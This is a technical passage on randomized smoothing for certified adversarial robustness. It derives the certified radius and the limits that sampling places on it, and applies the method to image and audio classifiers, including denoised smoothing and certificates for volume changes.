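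Let $\mu(z)$ be the probability density of noisy copies of $x$ at a point $z$, and $\mu_\delta(z)$ the density of noisy copies of $x + \delta$. Designing the worst model means choosing the set $S$ of points where it answers $A$. The set must have total probability $p$ under $\mu$ and as little as possible under $\mu_\delta$. Each point added to $S$ contributes $\mu(z)$ to the first total and $\mu_\delta(z)$ to the second, so the best choice is to add points with the lowest ratio $\mu_\delta(z)/\mu(z)$ first and stop when the first total reaches $p$. Neyman and Pearson proved this rule in 1933 to find the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart.

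The proof is an exchange argument. Let $S$ contain every point whose ratio is at most $t$, and let $S'$ be any other set with the same probability $p$ under $\mu$. The points only in $S'$ have the same total probability under $\mu$ as the points only in $S$. The points only in $S'$ all have ratios above $t$, while those only in $S$ have ratios of at most $t$, so $S'$ has at least as much probability under $\mu_\delta$ as $S$ does.

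For normal noise the ratio is

$$\frac{\mu_\delta(z)}{\mu(z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x) - \tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The likelihood ratio depends on $z$ only through $\delta \cdot (z - x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the attack. The worst set is therefore a half-space. The model answers $A$ on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and something else beyond it.

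That reduces a problem with thousands of dimensions to one dimension. Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $u$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. For the half-space to contain a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, the boundary has to lie at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The attack moves the input $\|\delta\|_2$ closer to the boundary, which leaves $A$ with a share of

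$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than one half exactly when

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of noisy copies get the answer $A$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, the radius is 0.64. A change of size 0.25 can reduce $A$'s share to 78% at worst, and a change of 0.5 can reduce it to 61%.

The formula assumes that all the votes $A$ fails to win go to one rival. If the defender also knows that no rival has a share above $p_B$, the same argument applied to the rival gives

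$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

If $A$ gets 60% of the vote and each rival gets at most 10%, this radius is $0.77\sigma$, while the simpler formula gives $0.25\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues still used the simpler formula because, on their images, the votes that didn't go to $A$ usually went to a single runner-up.

### What the theorem covers

The derivation doesn't depend on the network's weights or layers, so it avoids the difficulties with LSTMs and attention described in the previous section. The base model can have billions of parameters, use its own randomness, or be accessible only through an interface that returns answers. As Cullen and colleagues note, smoothing changes only what happens before the model's input and after its output. The input can also be a waveform, but text needs discrete noise and a different calculation.

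The certificate applies only to the smoothed model $g$, not to $f$ itself. If someone changes $f$ at a single point $x'$ very close to $x$ so that it gives a wrong answer there, $p$ and $R$ stay the same because a single point has probability zero under the noise. But $f$ now has an adversarial example well inside the certified radius. A developer who certifies the vote and then deploys $f$ alone to save computing time has no certificate for the deployed system.

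Cohen and colleagues also proved that $R$ is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares of $f$ alone. The base model could be the half-space itself, and its majority vote flips as soon as the change exceeds $R$. For a two-class linear model, smoothing changes none of the answers, and $R$ equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

For other models, $R$ can be very loose. Suppose the input is a single number, $\sigma = 1$, and the base model answers "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else. At 0, about 54% of noisy copies get a "yes", which gives a certified radius of 0.1. At any other input, fewer copies land in the "no" interval, so "yes" wins everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show that the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero while the true radius is infinite. A 54%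 vote share at one point is compatible with both this model and one whose "yes" region is a half-space, so the theorem has to allow for the half-space.

### From a finite sample to a certificate

In practice the defender has a finite number of votes. The certification algorithm of Cohen and colleagues has four steps.

1. Run the base model on a small sample of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
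2. Draw $n$ new noisy copies and count the votes $k$ for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower limit $\underline{p}$ on the candidate's true share that is valid with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson limit, published in 1934. It is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more votes out of $n$ would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$. If the true share were lower, a count at least as high as the one observed would have probability below $\alpha$. The limit is valid for every $n$, including samples too small for a normal approximation. This matters because the shares of interest are very close to 1, where normal approximations are poor.

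Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer and $\alpha$ is 0.001. The observed share is 0.99, the lower limit is about 0.9865, and the certified radius is about $2.21\sigma$, or 0.55 when $\sigma = 0.25$. If the defender knew the true share was 0.99, the radius would be $2.33\sigma$, so the allowance for chance reduces the radius by about 5%. The candidate needs roughly 5,155 of the 10,000 votes to be certified. With 5,100 the algorithm abstains, although the candidate is probably the true winner.

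The algorithm chooses the class on a separate first sample because a class that leads a sample may owe part of its lead to luck, and counting the same votes again would inflate its estimated share. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that chooses the class and counts its votes on one sample. If two classes are nearly tied, either can win by luck, so the probability of a false certificate can approach $2\alpha$, twice the stated failure probability. Halving $\alpha$ corrects this.

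Answering a user takes far fewer votes than certifying the answer. To answer, Cohen and colleagues use a second routine, which returns the leading class if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant and otherwise abstains. They tested both routines on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certifying an image with 100,000 votes took 110 seconds, while classifying one with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds. The second routine abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000.

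A change slightly smaller than $R$ can't make another class win, but it may bring the winner's share of the vote down to just over one half, where a routine with a limited sample will usually abstain. An attacker who only wants to stop a system from answering could therefore succeed inside the certified radius. As a fix, Cohen and colleagues mention certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

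### The ceiling set by sampling

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that $p$ is 1. If all $n$ copies get the same answer, the Clopper–Pearson limit is the value that solves $p^n = \alpha$, so the radius cannot exceed

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit on the share, $\alpha = 0.001$ | Largest radius | With $\sigma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
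| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

The ceiling applies to every model. The keyword spotter that answers "stop" to everything has an infinite true radius, but 10,000 votes can certify only $3.20\sigma$, and a million votes only $4.35\sigma$. Accepting ten times more risk, by raising $\alpha$ to 0.01, increases the limit for 10,000 votes only to $3.31\sigma$. A defender who wants a much larger certified radius has to add more noise.

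The ceiling also explains the sudden drop in plots of certified accuracy for smoothed models. The curve declines gently as the radius grows, then falls to zero at $R_{\max}$, where even the most robust test image can't be certified. The number of samples causes this drop, not the model.

Seferis and colleagues argue that a defender can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little loss. The loss depends on how close the votes are to unanimous. Going from 100,000 votes to 1,000 reduces the radius of a unanimous input by 35%, from $3.81\sigma$ to $2.46\sigma$. For an input where 80% of the copies agree, the radius falls by 15%, from about $0.83\sigma$ to $0.70\sigma$. A small sample therefore lowers certified accuracy only a little at small radii, but it shrinks the largest certificates considerably. For a model that takes seconds to write a reply, the time saved may well justify the smaller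 radii.

### Averages of scores

Some models don't vote for a class. An encoder returns a vector, and the property of interest may be how similar that vector is to a stored one, which is a number on a continuous scale. The theorem has a second form for this case. Let $h$ be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1, and let $\hat h(x)$ be the average of $h(x + \varepsilon)$ over the noise. Then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$, a result that Cohen and colleagues credit to Levine and co-authors and to Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. In terms of the score itself,

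$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x)) - \tfrac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; \hat h(x + \delta) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x)) + \tfrac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

If $h$ is 1 where $f$ answers $A$ and 0 elsewhere, then $\hat h(x)$ is the vote share for $A$ and the left-hand side is the expression derived above. The swap argument also works for scores between 0 and 1, because it does not require each point to count entirely for or against $A$.

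Searching for the Lipschitz constant of an unmodified network, as in the previous section, usually gives an enormous or infinite result. Smoothing any network produces a function with a known constant. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ makes the bound considerably sharper. Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, under which $\hat h$ can change by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma \approx 0.80/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Starting from a score of 0.9, the simpler bound guarantees a score above 0.5 for changes up to $0.50\sigma$, while the sharper bound guarantees it up to $1.28\sigma$.

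The threshold need not be one half. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, study a safety filter that flags an input when its smoothed score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The flag then stays on within the radius

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right).$$

For a smoothed score of 0.9, lowering $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from $1.28\sigma$ to $2.56\sigma$. The increase comes entirely from flagging more inputs, including harmless ones, and not from a more robust network. A radius for such a filter means little without the share of harmless inputs it flags at the same threshold.

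Estimating an average score also takes more samples than counting votes, because the Clopper–Pearson limit only covers yes-or-no outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1. Its lower bound is the observed average minus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$, which is 0.0186 for 10,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.001$. An observed average of 0.99 certifies that the average score stays above one half within a radius of $1.90\sigma$, compared with $2.21\sigma$ for 99% of the votes. The largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify drops from $3.20\sigma$ to $2.08\sigma$. Other inequalities recover some of the lost radius when the scores vary little from copy to copy.

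### More noise gives larger radii and worse answers

For a fixed $p$, the radius is proportional to $\sigma$, but adding noise also destroys information that the base model needs, so its answers get worse and $p$ falls. The Euclidean length of the noise is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has length 97, almost 200 times the radius of 0.5 that papers often quote for this noise level. The radius is so much smaller because the proof uses only the part of the noise that lies along the attacker's direction.

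A network trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet network on noisy images, with the same $\sigma$ that they used for certification. The table gives the certified accuracy of each smoothed model.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
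| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

Each row is a separate model, and the defender has to choose one. Quadrupling the noise extends the reach of the certificates from 0.95 to 3.81, but ordinary accuracy falls from 67% to 44%. The zeros are the sampling ceiling at work. (A summary table in the same paper credits the model with $\sigma = 0.5$ with the 19% at radius 2.0. That must be a slip, since 100,000 votes at that noise level cannot certify more than 1.91.)

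A change of ℓ2 size 1.0 is enough to move one pixel value across its full range or 1,000 values by 8 grey levels each, but not to move every value by even one level.

A picture at 224 by 224 pixels can carry four times the $\sigma$ of the same picture at 56 by 56 and remain about as recognisable, because averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of four. Cohen and colleagues present this as an answer to the worry that the formula for $R$ ignores the number of dimensions. But the larger picture also has about four times the Euclidean length, so the radius relative to that length stays roughly the same.

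Smoothing still compared well with the methods of the previous section. Cohen and colleagues tested it on smaller images against a network that Wong and co-authors had trained to be verifiable. With the same small architecture, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. With a larger network, it certified more images than every version of Wong and co-authors' network at every radius. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Wong and co-authors' certificates are deterministic, while smoothing's can fail with probability 0.001.

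Better training raises $p$ and leaves the proof unchanged. Salman and colleagues attacked the smoothed model during training by searching for a single change to the image that lowered the average score over several noisy copies. They then trained the network on noisy versions of the altered image. This increased ImageNet certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Training against ordinary attacks on the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it prepares the network for worst-case changes to clean images, while the vote depends on how the network handles noisy ones. Adversarial training itself comes with no guarantee, but the certificate doesn't need one because it comes from counting votes after training.

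### Denoising before classification

Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, lets a developer use a pretrained classifier without retraining it on noisy images. It puts a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise. The theorem allows any base model, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as $f$. A poor denoiser lowers $p$ and shrinks the radius, but it cannot invalidate the certificate.

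The early denoisers were poor. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to recover pictures from random noise. During that training, a picture $x$ becomes $\sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $a$, between 0 and 1, depends on the noise level. The defender picks the level at which $(1-a)/a = \sigma^2$ and multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{a}$, so that the model receives exactly the type of input it was trained on.

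Diffusion models normally generate a picture in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues used one step, which gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. The classifier did worse on pictures from the full process, which adds new noise at each step and fills in sharp details that were never in the original, sometimes turning the object into something else. In a later experiment on small images in the same paper, however, a multi-step method that adds no new noise beat the single step.

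The classifier was 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet images, and neither network received further training. The table compares the best result at each radius among the noise levels tested.

| ImageNet certified accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Custom denoiser, 2020 | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
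| Best specially trained model before 2022 | 57% | 45% | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |

The 71% at radius 0.5 beat the previous record by 14 percentage points in 2022. Carlini and colleagues claim an advantage up to radius 2.0, but the figures they list for one rival are slightly higher at 1.5 and 2.0, and the diffusion denoiser is well behind at 3.0. They suspect this is because the denoiser invents content when the noise is very heavy. The sample size probably also contributed. They used 10,000 votes per ImageNet image, so with $\sigma = 1$ at most three votes can dissent if an image is to be certified at radius 3.0. With the 100,000 votes that Cohen and colleagues used, about 100 could dissent, which is three times the share.

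Some of the gain comes from a better classifier with more training data. Carlini and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with an ordinary classifier trained only on that dataset. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63% to 56%, which is competitive with earlier methods but no longer ahead of them. Adapting the classifier to denoised images raised certified accuracy to 64%. The denoiser's training also mattered. A fixed classifier got 60% of denoised images right when the denoiser was trained only at noise level $\sigma = 0.5$, and 72% when it was trained on the full range of noise levels.

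Certification takes a lot of computing time. Denoising and classifying one noisy ImageNet picture took 1.5 seconds on a data-centre GPU, so at that rate a certificate from 10,000 copies takes a little over four hours. The copies can be processed in parallel, so 100 GPUs could finish in two and a half minutes.

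## Certified radii for sound, measured in decibels

Randomized smoothing certifies robustness to changes in the vector that receives the noise. For an image, that vector is the pixels. For a recording, it could be the waveform or the log-mel spectrogram, and the software may also clip or rescale the waveform after adding the noise. Park and colleagues tested all three versions on the same recordings and published enough numbers for readers to check where each result comes from.

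They used two collections of real recordings. Speech Commands contains spoken words, which they cut or padded to one second and sorted into 12 classes. ESC-50 contains five-second environmental sounds, which they tested 400 at a time in five rotating folds. They resampled everything to 16,000 samples per second and scaled each clip to a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1. The classifier is a small convolutional network that first computes a 64-band log-mel spectrogram from the input waveform. They trained it on slightly noisy waveforms (standard deviation 0.005) and repeated every experiment with three random seeds. For each certificate, they used 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 to count the votes, with $\alpha = 0.001$.

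With the noise on the waveform and no processing in between, the results were as follows. Certified accuracy here counts any radius above zero.

| Recordings | σ | Certified accuracy | Median radius | Median certified SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, 1 s | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 0.0080 | 84.0 dB |
| | 0.005 | 92.6% | 0.0160 | 78.0 dB |
| | 0.01 | 92.7% | 0.0320 | 71.9 dB |
| | 0.02 | 92.1% | 0.0640 | 65.9 dB |
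| Environmental sounds, 5 s | 0.0025 | 68.7% | 0.0080 | 91.0 dB |
| | 0.005 | 68.5% | 0.0160 | 85.0 dB |
| | 0.01 | 68.2% | 0.0320 | 78.9 dB |
| | 0.02 | 65.5% | 0.0640 | 72.9 dB |

### Median radii at the sampling ceiling

Every median radius in the table is 3.20 times its σ, the previous section's sampling ceiling for 10,000 votes. A single different vote would lower a clip's radius to 3.11σ, so at least half of the clips behind each median received 10,000 identical votes.

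The medians therefore depend on the noise level and the number of votes, but hardly at all on the model. With 100,000 votes and the same network, the medians could rise to at most 3.81σ, a gain of 1.5 dB.

The paper gives only the share of clips with a radius above zero, which is less informative than certified accuracy at a fixed radius. The published figures imply that between 42% and 92% of the keyword clips are both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.064.

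### From the noise level to the certified level

A recording with $T$ samples and RMS level $s$ has Euclidean length $s\sqrt{T}$. The SNR of the smoothing noise is $20\log_{10}(s/\sigma)$. Dividing the recording's length by the certified radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ and converting to decibels gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{cert}} = \underbrace{20\log_{10}\frac{s}{\sigma}}_{\text{SNR of the noise}} + 10\log_{10}T - 20\log_{10}\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

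For keywords at $\sigma = 0.02$, the noise has an SNR of 33.98 dB. One second of audio at 16 kHz adds 42.04 dB, and a unanimous vote subtracts 10.10 dB. The total of 65.92 dB matches Park and colleagues' measured value to two decimal places.

The formula also explains why the certified SNR is 7 dB higher for environmental sounds than for spoken words at every noise level. A higher certified SNR is a weaker guarantee. Park and colleagues correctly attribute the difference to the energy of the waveforms, but since every clip has an RMS level of 1, the energy depends only on the length. The environmental clips have five times as many samples, which adds $10\log_{10}5 = 6.99$ dB, so the difference comes from clip length and not from the kind of sound.

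The term $10\log_{10}T$ is the main difficulty for long recordings. The noise is spread over all $T$ samples, while the proof uses only the part along the attacker's direction.

| Duration at 16 kHz | Certified change lies below the noise by | Certified SNR with noise at 34 dB | Noise SNR needed to certify 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 31.9 dB | 65.9 dB | −1.9 dB |
| 3 s | 36.7 dB | 70.7 dB | −6.7 dB |
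| 5 s | 38.9 dB | 72.9 dB | −8.9 dB |
| 30 s | 46.7 dB | 80.7 dB | −16.7 dB |

These figures assume that the model gives the same answer on all 10,000 noisy copies. In the 30-second case, the certified change is about 47 dB quieter than the noise added to certify it, or roughly 1/217 of its amplitude. To certify changes at an SNR of 30 dB, the defender would have to add noise with almost seven times the amplitude of the speech.

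A smaller majority weakens the guarantee further, but vote share matters less than duration. Dropping from a unanimous vote to a known share of 90% reduces the certified radius by 8 dB.

Some ways of increasing $T$ are harmless. Recording the same second at 48 kHz triples the number of samples and adds 4.8 dB, but it also spreads the noise over three times the bandwidth. The defender can therefore raise σ by 4.8 dB without adding noise to the band that contains the speech, which cancels the increase. Unless the software rescales the clip afterwards, padding with silence has no effect either, because it raises $T$ and lowers the RMS level by the same number of decibels.

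Longer sounds can also carry more evidence, which might offset some of the loss. A 30-second siren can be recognisable in noise that would hide one second of it. A spoken request usually doesn't have this redundancy, because each word occurs once and the model has to recognise it through the noise.

The certified SNR describes the total size of a change, wherever it falls. For the keyword clips at $\sigma = 0.02$, the ball includes a one-sample click with a height of 0.064, only 24 dB below the RMS level, and a 10-millisecond burst 46 dB below it. The guarantee is therefore stronger than 66 dB suggests against an attacker who has to hide a change in a short stretch of the recording.

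### A ball of spectrograms

Park and colleagues also added the noise to the log-mel spectrogram. At $\sigma = 0.02$, this certified 68.4% of the environmental sounds, compared with 65.5% for noise on the waveform. On keywords, log-mel noise certified 91.6% and waveform noise 92.1%. Someone who compared only the percentages might choose log-mel smoothing for environmental sounds because it appears more robust.

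The two values of σ are in different units, however. On the waveform, 0.02 is 2% of the recording's RMS level, while on the spectrogram it is an amount added to the logarithm of each cell's energy. If the logarithm is natural and the features are not rescaled, the noise changes the energy in each cell by about 2%, or 0.09 dB. The largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify would then allow a change of 0.28 dB in one cell if every other cell stayed the same.

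Converting the units would not solve the problem, because the two balls contain different changes. Flipping the sign of every sample leaves the log-mel spectrogram unchanged, since the front end squares the Fourier coefficients. But the flip moves a one-second clip by 253 in waveform distance, almost 4,000 times the certified radius of 0.064. Conversely, a very faint hiss can double the energy of a nearly silent spectrogram cell while staying well inside the waveform ball. Doubling the energy moves the cell by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, about 11 times the feature radius.

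A feature certificate can still protect against someone who can alter the spectrogram inside the software, or help test how stable the later stages are. Turning it into a waveform certificate also requires bounds on the front end, such as those of Ryou and colleagues. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) likewise includes the squaring and the logarithm in its proofs for speech.

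### Clipping after the noise

Clipping sets every sample above 1 to 1 and every sample below −1 to −1, much as sound hardware does at the limits of its range. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveforms at $\sigma = 0.0025$, certified accuracy fell from 92.3% to 80.1% on keywords and from 68.7% to 53.7% on environmental sounds.

The certificate still covers the same ball of waveforms when the software clips the noisy input. The software adds noise to $x$, applies the clipping function $C$ and then classifies the result, so the base model is $f(C(\cdot))$ instead of $f$. The smoothing theorem allows any base model, so its guarantee still holds for every $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2$ below the certified radius.

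Park and colleagues explain this correctly in their theory, but contradict it in their experimental section by writing that such processing changes "the perturbation set being certified". If a deployed system clips every recording, its developer needs the certificate for $f(C(\cdot))$. A certificate is misleading when the system is certified with clipping but deployed without it, or the other way round.

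The ratio of the length of the total change reaching the classifier to the length of the noise shows how much the processing matters. The ratio was 1 without processing. With clipping, it was 272 for keywords and 231 for environmental sounds, and with peak normalisation it was 351 for both.

These large ratios come mostly from the scale of the recordings, not the noise. A recording with an RMS level of 1 must go beyond ±1 somewhere, unless every sample is exactly 1 or −1, so clipping at ±1 distorts the signal even before noise is added. Even a pure tone at this level peaks at 1.41, and clipping it causes a change of 21% of its RMS level, which would give a ratio of 85 at $\sigma = 0.0025$. Speech has higher peaks, and the ratio of 272 at the same $\sigma$ corresponds to a change of 68% of the signal's RMS level. With eight times the noise, the same distortion would give a ratio of about 34.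 If the team had scaled the recordings to an RMS level of 0.1, most peaks would have fitted within the range and the ratio would have been near 1. The drop in certified accuracy probably comes from giving badly distorted speech to a network trained on undistorted speech.

The figure for peak normalisation doesn't match the formula in the paper. As printed, the rule multiplies the noisy recording by the ratio of the clean peak to the noisy peak. At this noise level that is close to 1, so the total change should be about as long as the noise. A ratio of 351 fits a different rule, which divides each recording by its own peak. It would imply that peaks are typically about 8 times the RMS level, or 18 dB above it, which is plausible for speech. (The paper also gives the average relative difference between the two lengths. For clipping and peak normalisation, this should be the ratio minus 1, but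 it is off by between 1% and 4%, so the two columns cannot be averages over the same samples.)

Restoring the RMS level after adding the noise is nearly harmless, with a ratio of 0.99999. For the main results, Park and colleagues compute each clip's gain from the clean recording, but a deployed system has only the recording that the attacker has already changed. Rescaling that recording to an RMS level of 1 can increase its distance from the clean one, but by less than one part in ten million for a change at 66 dB.

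### How the certificates compare with attacks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, attacked a classifier for the ten spoken digits in Speech Commands. The attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% within an ℓ2 limit of 0.253, the size of a change that moves each of 16,000 samples by 0.002.

If the samples lie between −1 and 1, as they usually do, a one-second clip has an L2 norm of at most 126.5, so the attack had an SNR of at most 54 dB. For a clip whose peaks just reach the limits of that range and are 8 times its RMS level, the SNR would be about 36 dB. Speaker recognition is similarly fragile. In a comparison of defences by Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), iterative attacks that could change each sample by more than 0.001 reduced an undefended system's accuracy to less than 10%.

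A certificate at 66 dB covers changes up to a quarter of the amplitude of an attack at 54 dB, or about 1/32 of the amplitude of one at 36 dB. This gap doesn't show how robust Park and colleagues' keyword spotter is, because the attacks targeted other networks. Wu and colleagues also chose their attack budget in advance, so smaller attacks might have worked too.

Park and colleagues tested σ only up to 0.02, where the noise is a faint hiss 34 dB below the speech and any change in keyword accuracy was within the variation between runs. Cohen and colleagues found that more noise eventually reduces accuracy greatly, but the keyword experiment didn't reach that point. Each doubling of σ improves the guarantee by 6 dB as long as the votes stay unanimous. Certifying changes 54 dB below the speech would take noise 22 dB below it, and a keyword spotter trained on that noise might well remain accurate.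 Certifying changes 36 dB below the speech would be much harder, because the noise would be only 4 dB below it.

Whether smoothing or a deterministic method certifies larger changes depends on the speech task. A certified SNR of 66 dB covers every change in which no sample moves by more than 1/2,000 of the RMS level. With peaks 18 dB above that level, this limit is −84 dB on the scale used by Ryou and colleagues, who measure changes against the recording's peak. Their deterministic method certified their 35-word classifier, which does a similar job to the keyword spotter, on 46% of clips at −100 dB, so smoothing covers changes about six times larger on this task. On spoken digits, they certified 70% of recordings at −80 dB, a change about one and a half times as large as smoothing covers. Smoothing also has a small probability of issuing a false certificate and needs 10,000 runs of the model.

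### Much louder noise, with a denoiser

Wu and colleagues' defence, AudioPure, places DiffWave, a pretrained diffusion model that generates waveforms, in front of an unmodified classifier. In its ordinary form, AudioPure adds a little noise to the recording and removes it again in three small steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's change as well. Under an ℓ2 attack that reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, AudioPure kept 84% accuracy, compared with 65% for adversarial training. This result applies only to the attacks tested, although the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

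The certificates use the recipe of Carlini and colleagues from the previous section, with much more noise, a single denoising step and 100,000 votes. The baseline was a classifier trained on noisy recordings. The second row of the table converts each radius to an SNR for a clip whose peaks just reach ±1 and are 8 times its RMS level.

| Certified accuracy on spoken digits | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
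|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR of the change | – | 36 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB | 20 dB |
| Trained with noise, σ = 0.5 | 49% | 39% | 33% | 14% | 3% |
| AudioPure, σ = 0.5 | 45% | 40% | 35% | 21% | 13% |
| Trained with noise, σ = 1.0 | 18% | 15% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| AudioPure, σ = 1.0 | 27% | 22% | 16% | 12% | 8% |

These guarantees cover changes as large as real attacks, but the smoothed models are poor recognisers. The best gets about half of the digits right, while the unsmoothed classifier scored 100% on clean recordings. For the clip in the second row, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has four times the amplitude of the speech. A classifier that always gives the same digit would score about 10% at every radius in the table, so the entries below 10% are worse than a constant answer.

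The denoiser helps mainly at large radii. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it trails by four percentage points at radius 0, but leads by one at radius 0.25 and by ten at radius 1.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that a classifier trained directly on very heavy noise may fail to learn, while the diffusion model can still recover some speech.

Certified accuracy is 40% at a radius of 0.25, while AudioPure kept 84% accuracy under attack with a nearly equal budget of 0.253. The two figures come from different systems, so looseness in the proof doesn't explain the whole gap. The attacked system used three small diffusion steps, which add far less noise than the certified system's $\sigma = 0.5$ and leave the digits much easier to recognise. With so little noise, though, the sampling ceiling would keep its certified radius small.

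The definition of the noise level is also unclear. In their appendix, Wu and colleagues multiply the noise by $\sqrt{\sigma}$ instead of σ, which would make the standard deviation 0.71 in the rows labelled 0.5. The rows for $\sigma = 1.0$ are the same under either reading.

The loudest noise in Park and colleagues' experiments was about 46 dB quieter, relative to the speech, than the quietest noise in the AudioPure certificates, and neither team tested levels in between. With 100,000 votes, a certificate as large as the attack budget requires σ of at least 0.066, which for the same clip means noise about 5 dB below the speech. A listener can usually make out a single word at that level, so a keyword spotter with useful accuracy and a useful radius may be possible somewhere in this range.

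Wu and colleagues also tried a diffusion model that cleans the spectrogram instead of the waveform, but its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was much lower, at 49%. They think the spectrogram has already lost information that the waveform model can use. The choice of denoiser would affect the size of a certificate but not the kind of change it covers. If the noise is added to the waveform, the certificate covers changes to the waveform, even if the denoiser works on the spectrogram.

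Computing the certificates is slow. Denoising and classifying one copy of a one-second clip takes 0.55 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so processing 100,000 copies one after another would take about 15 hours.

### Certifying a volume change

The certified ℓ2 ball is so small because it has to cover changes in every direction. Some changes to a recording, such as a change in volume, have only one degree of freedom. Raising the volume by 1 dB multiplies every sample by 1.12, which is a change at an SNR of 18 dB. For a one-second clip, the ℓ2 norm of this change is about 240 times the radius of 0.064, yet nobody would expect it to turn "yes" into "no".

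Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, randomise the parameter of the change instead of the samples. For volume, the transformation is

$$\psi_\beta(x) = 10^{\beta/20}\,x,$$

where β is in decibels. Changing the volume by γ and then by β is the same as changing it once by $\gamma + \beta$. The defender draws many values of β from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, runs the model at each of these volumes and takes a vote. An attacker who first changes the volume by γ only shifts the centre of this distribution from 0 to γ. The proof from the previous section then applies in one dimension, and the vote is safe for every volume change smaller than

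$$|\gamma| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) \text{ decibels.}$$

With $\sigma = 3$ dB and 90% of the votes, the radius is 3.8 dB. The length of the recording doesn't appear in the formula, because the noise has one dimension whether the clip lasts one second or thirty.

Fischer and colleagues tried this on 100 one-second clips from Speech Commands, with 30 commands to tell apart. The base model was right on 93. The smoothed model was right and certified on 92% for volume changes up to 1 dB, 89% up to 2 dB, 83% up to 3 dB and 69% up to 4 dB. (The paper translates these radii into "±1.12" to "±1.58 dB", but those numbers are the amplitude factors that correspond to 1 and 4 dB.)

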